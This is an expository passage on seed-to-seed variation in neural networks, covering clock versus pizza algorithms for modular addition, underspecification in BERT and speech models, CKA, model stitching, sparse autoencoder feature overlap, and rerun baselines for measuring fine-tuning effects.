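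The two networks in the table differ in architecture as well as in their random numbers, because the pizza network's attention is fixed. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks with weak attention learned the pizza method and those with strong attention learned the clock method, with possible hybrids in between. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy arranged the input numbers in circles, so other solutions are common.

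### One algorithm or two

Later work disputes that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied the first hidden layer of networks trained on the same task. Most of its units respond to a sum of two waves, one in a and one in b:

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

If each unit has the same phase for both numbers (φ_L = φ_R), the activity of units that share a frequency lies on a flat disc, the set of pizza midpoints. If the phases are unrelated, it lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the original clock and pizza networks and found the disc in both. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in each network.

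They then compared the phases across hundreds of networks per architecture. On their scale, the two kinds of transformer were 0.03 apart, while each was 0.17 to 0.20 away from a simpler network that receives the two numbers side by side. They also found that neither of the earlier tests always distinguishes the two kinds of transformer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same case more abstractly. In both kinds of network, each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the correct answer is the number that belongs to every set.

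This evidence is strong for the first layer, but the networks' logits still differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves rate the difference between the two transformers on the test of a and b as very strong. The remaining dispute is partly about how much detail belongs in the description of an algorithm. Predicting which sums fail when part of the network is damaged requires the finer description, but the coarser one may be better for studying whether networks tend to find similar solutions.

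### Same test accuracy, different answers elsewhere

The test in the adding task covers every input, but real test sets cover very few, so two runs can differ mainly on untested inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the data order and the initial weights of the final classifier.

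On MNLI, the 100 models looked almost interchangeable. Their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of models disagreed on 6.9% of examples on average. Their disagreement-error ratio was about 0.43, much lower than the running pair's 1.07.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This usually works on MNLI, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the 100 models. Because HANS is scored with only two labels, the best and worst models must disagree on 66.2% of these examples, nearly ten times the average disagreement rate on MNLI.

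Most of the variation was in one of the six main categories of HANS, so average accuracy over the whole test would have hidden much of it. The differences may also correspond to distinct groups of solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that grouped the 100 models by whether paths of low loss connect them in weight space. This grouping almost exactly separated the models that relied on word overlap from those that used sentence structure. Jordan found no sign of such groups in ordinary image classifiers, but he tested them on images like those they had trained on.

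The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020). A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently on other data.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same pattern in a speech model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they fine-tuned a pretrained speech recognizer on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six seeds. All six runs started from identical weights, so they differed only in data order, dropout and small variations in the GPU's arithmetic. Their word error rates on new audiobook recordings were within 0.04 points of one another. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, the error rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the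 best audiobook score did worst.

Some of this is because harder audio produces more errors, so there is more to vary. Dividing the standard deviation across seeds by the average error rate corrects for that, but the ratio still rose from 1.1% on easy audiobook recordings to 4.7% on hard ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Across three seeds of a model four times as large, the spread was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

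Resampling the test data would not have revealed this instability. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate on another test, results from the six seeds spanned 4.68 points, while the 95% bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. To account for variation between seeds, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term to the statistics used to compare medical imaging models, so claiming that one model is better than another requires stronger evidence.

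Differences between seeds do not always carry over from one test set to another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often it can be proved that small changes to an input leave a network's answer unchanged. On handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 0.966. On a dataset of Martian frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so choosing the best-scoring seed there would help much less on new data.

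Image classifiers also diverge on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues found that, on images of house numbers, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between separate CIFAR-10 runs was about 2.5 times that between checkpoints of one run. (The ratio is more informative than the absolute values because their formula sums the divergences of the five networks without dividing by five.) On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gap between separate runs and variants of one run widened as the corruption grew.

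However, networks do not always disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Jiang and colleagues' networks, trained on photographs, mostly made the same mistakes on cartoons. HANS works because McCoy and colleagues suspected a specific shortcut and wrote sentences on which it fails. Without such a guess, high agreement on an unusual dataset may only mean that the dataset does not test the relevant difference.

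### Same features, different answers

Disagreement can also overstate how differently two networks work. The linear classifiers of Summers and Dinneen have no hidden layers, so any two of them use the same features, the pixel values. Yet pairs of these classifiers disagreed on more images than pairs of ResNet-18 networks, which learn their own features.

A short calculation shows how this happens. In a task with two classes, let m be one network's margin (the gap between its two logits) on an image, and let the second network's margin be m + ε, where ε is a small difference unrelated to m. The networks disagree when m and m + ε have opposite signs, which requires m to lie in an interval of length |ε| next to zero. If f(0) is the share of images per unit of margin near zero, then

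$$d\approx f(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon|$$

If the margins are spread evenly from −5 to 5, so that f(0) is 0.1, and the two networks' margins differ by 0.5 on average, the networks disagree on 5% of images. If the margins were spread evenly from −50 to 50, the same average difference would produce only 0.5% disagreement. The disagreement rate depends as much on how many images lie near the boundary as on how much the networks' margins differ.

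### Looking at the hidden layers

Comparing the networks' internal activity directly could settle such cases, but the same information can appear in different units or directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses steering vectors to illustrate this difficulty. A steering vector is a model's average activity on one kind of text, such as positive sentences, minus its average activity on another, such as negative sentences. Adding the vector to the model's activity should push its output toward the first kind of text.

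In small transformers that shared their input and output layers, a vector found in one seed worked about equally well in other seeds, where its effect was 1.02 times its effect in the original seed. Three vectors from one seed of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model transferred less well, producing a KL divergence in other seeds that was 1.8 to 10 times that in the original seed. A direction found in one network can have a very different effect in another network trained the same way.

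Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching individual units. For each network, let a table X or Y hold the activity of one layer, with a row per input and a column per unit, after subtracting each column's mean. In its linear form,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}$$

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is between 0 and 1. Shuffling or rotating the units of one network does not change it, because CKA depends only on which inputs produce similar activity.

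Summers and Dinneen computed CKA between pairs of networks at six layers, using 25 ResNet-14 networks per condition. Changing the source of randomness made little difference to CKA, as with the three output measures. The sources differed most after the first block of layers, but even there the differences were small compared with those between layers.

A high CKA does not guarantee that two layers contain the same features, because CKA gives much more weight to directions with high variance. Suppose each network has two uncorrelated units with variances of 10 and 1. If the first unit is identical in both networks and the second is unrelated, CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99. The low-variance unit might still determine the answer on some inputs, as a unit that registers word order could in the BERT models.

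Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. It connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other, usually through a simple added layer, and measures the accuracy of the combined network. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* applies a stricter version to pairs of the fine-tuned BERTs, passing the activations across unchanged. This is possible because all 100 models started from the same pretrained weights. Networks trained from scratch with different seeds would fail this stricter test even if they differed only in the order of their neurons.

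If accuracy stays high after stitching with an added layer, the second network's later layers can extract what they need from the first network's activity, but the first network may not use that information itself.

### Features that depend on the measuring tool

Sparse autoencoders could make the comparison more concrete by giving a list of readable features for each network, but the list depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations of the same language model, in the same order, but with different starting weights.

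Each autoencoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is its contribution to the reconstructed activity. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

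Autoencoders with about 32,000 features shared 42% of them when trained on a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared 30% when trained on Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so they were not just noise. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

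The overlap fell with more features and rose with longer training. It was also higher with an older training method. Earlier work using that method and smaller autoencoders found more than 90% overlap on GPT-2, another language model. The 30% figure therefore describes one setup, not sparse autoencoders in general.

These autoencoders were all trained on the same language model, so these numbers are a baseline for comparing two language models. If autoencoders trained on two different seeds of a model like Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, that would not be evidence that the two models differ, because autoencoders trained on a single model also share 30%. A fair study would subtract the disagreement between autoencoders trained on one model, much as the excess disagreement between recipes subtracts the disagreement within each recipe.

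### When similar outputs force similar features

The mathematics of the output layer gives a reason to expect some link between a network's outputs and its internal activity. In most classifiers and language models, the logit of class y is the product f(x) · g(y), where f(x) is the activity of the last hidden layer and g(y) is a vector of output weights for the class. Earlier work proved that if two such networks give exactly the same probabilities on every input, the last-layer activity of one is an invertible linear transformation of the other's. The proof assumes that the vectors span the whole space, which requires more classes than units in that layer.

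In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that a small KL divergence between two networks' output distributions does not guarantee similar representations. They construct a second network from the first by rearranging its classes. For instance, the cluster of "cat" images moves to where the "ship" cluster was, and the output vectors move with it. Both networks still assign each image to the same class, but no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other.

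Lengthening all the output vectors makes both networks more confident, so they give the wrong classes almost no probability and the KL divergence between the networks shrinks. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length grew from 3 to 18, while the similarity of the networks' last-layer activity stayed at about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two networks can therefore both come arbitrarily close to perfect log loss with entirely different arrangements of the classes.

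The rearrangement does change the order of the unlikely classes, and taking logarithms keeps those differences visible. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance between two networks using the variance of the differences between their log-probabilities, after rescaling. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the networks' last-layer activity is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in that layer. Dissimilarity cannot exceed 1 by an amount that matters in practice, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.0005 for a layer with 1,000 units.

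They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with only two units in the last layer, so that the clusters could be plotted in two dimensions. In one run the truck cluster lay between the car and ship clusters, and in another it lay between the car and horse clusters. The test losses were nearly equal (1.19 and 1.18), and the similarity between the two runs' last-layer activations was 0.55. This illustrates the theorem less well than it may seem to, because the KL divergence between the two runs was large, at about 1.1.

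Independently trained networks may become more alike as they get wider. On an artificial task with 20 seeds per setting, wider networks had closer log-probabilities and more similar last-layer activity. The theory does not cover earlier layers, so even very close log-probabilities would not show whether two networks compute the last layer's input in the same way.

### Comparing a change with a rerun

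Researchers often compare a model's internals before and after further training and attribute the difference to the training. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (October 2026), Chen, Le and colleagues argued that such a difference means little without knowing how much two runs of the same training would differ.

The experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and an autoencoder trained on the original model. Each model's graph links a feature in layer 14 to a feature in layer 22 if the two tend to be active on the same texts, and keeps only the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is 1 minus the fraction of links in either graph that appear in both. The table gives the distances for three methods of further training: supervised training on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and reinforcement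 learning, which rewards good answers.

| Further training | Distance between two reruns | Distance from the original model | Runs farther from the original than any two reruns from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| Supervised, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Preference (29 steps), Qwen3-1.7B | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
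| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised training replaced about 300 of the 10,000 links in Qwen3-1.7B, while about 180 differed between two reruns. A researcher with a single run could easily mistake some of the changes specific to that run for effects of the method. The changes from preference training and reinforcement learning are too close to the variation between reruns to detect reliably. Chen and colleagues leave open the possibility that these methods had an effect, because all runs could share a change no larger than that variation.

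They also prove that if the original model were no different from one more rerun, the chance that it would be farther from each of k runs than the runs are from each other is at most 1/(k + 1). Four runs therefore cannot guarantee a p-value below 0.2, even though they form six pairs, and reaching 0.05 would take 19 runs. Rebuilding the same graph on a different type of graphics chip also moved it by about as much as changing the seed.

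Chen and colleagues found that supervised training reproducibly changed the graph, but their results do not show that it changed the model's mechanism, and they do not claim that it did. Intervening on the features whose links had changed affected the outputs on average 12 times as much as intervening on a matched random set, so these features do matter. But the test of whether their role was specific to the trained model reversed direction at two of the three graph sizes, and the third failed a quality check.
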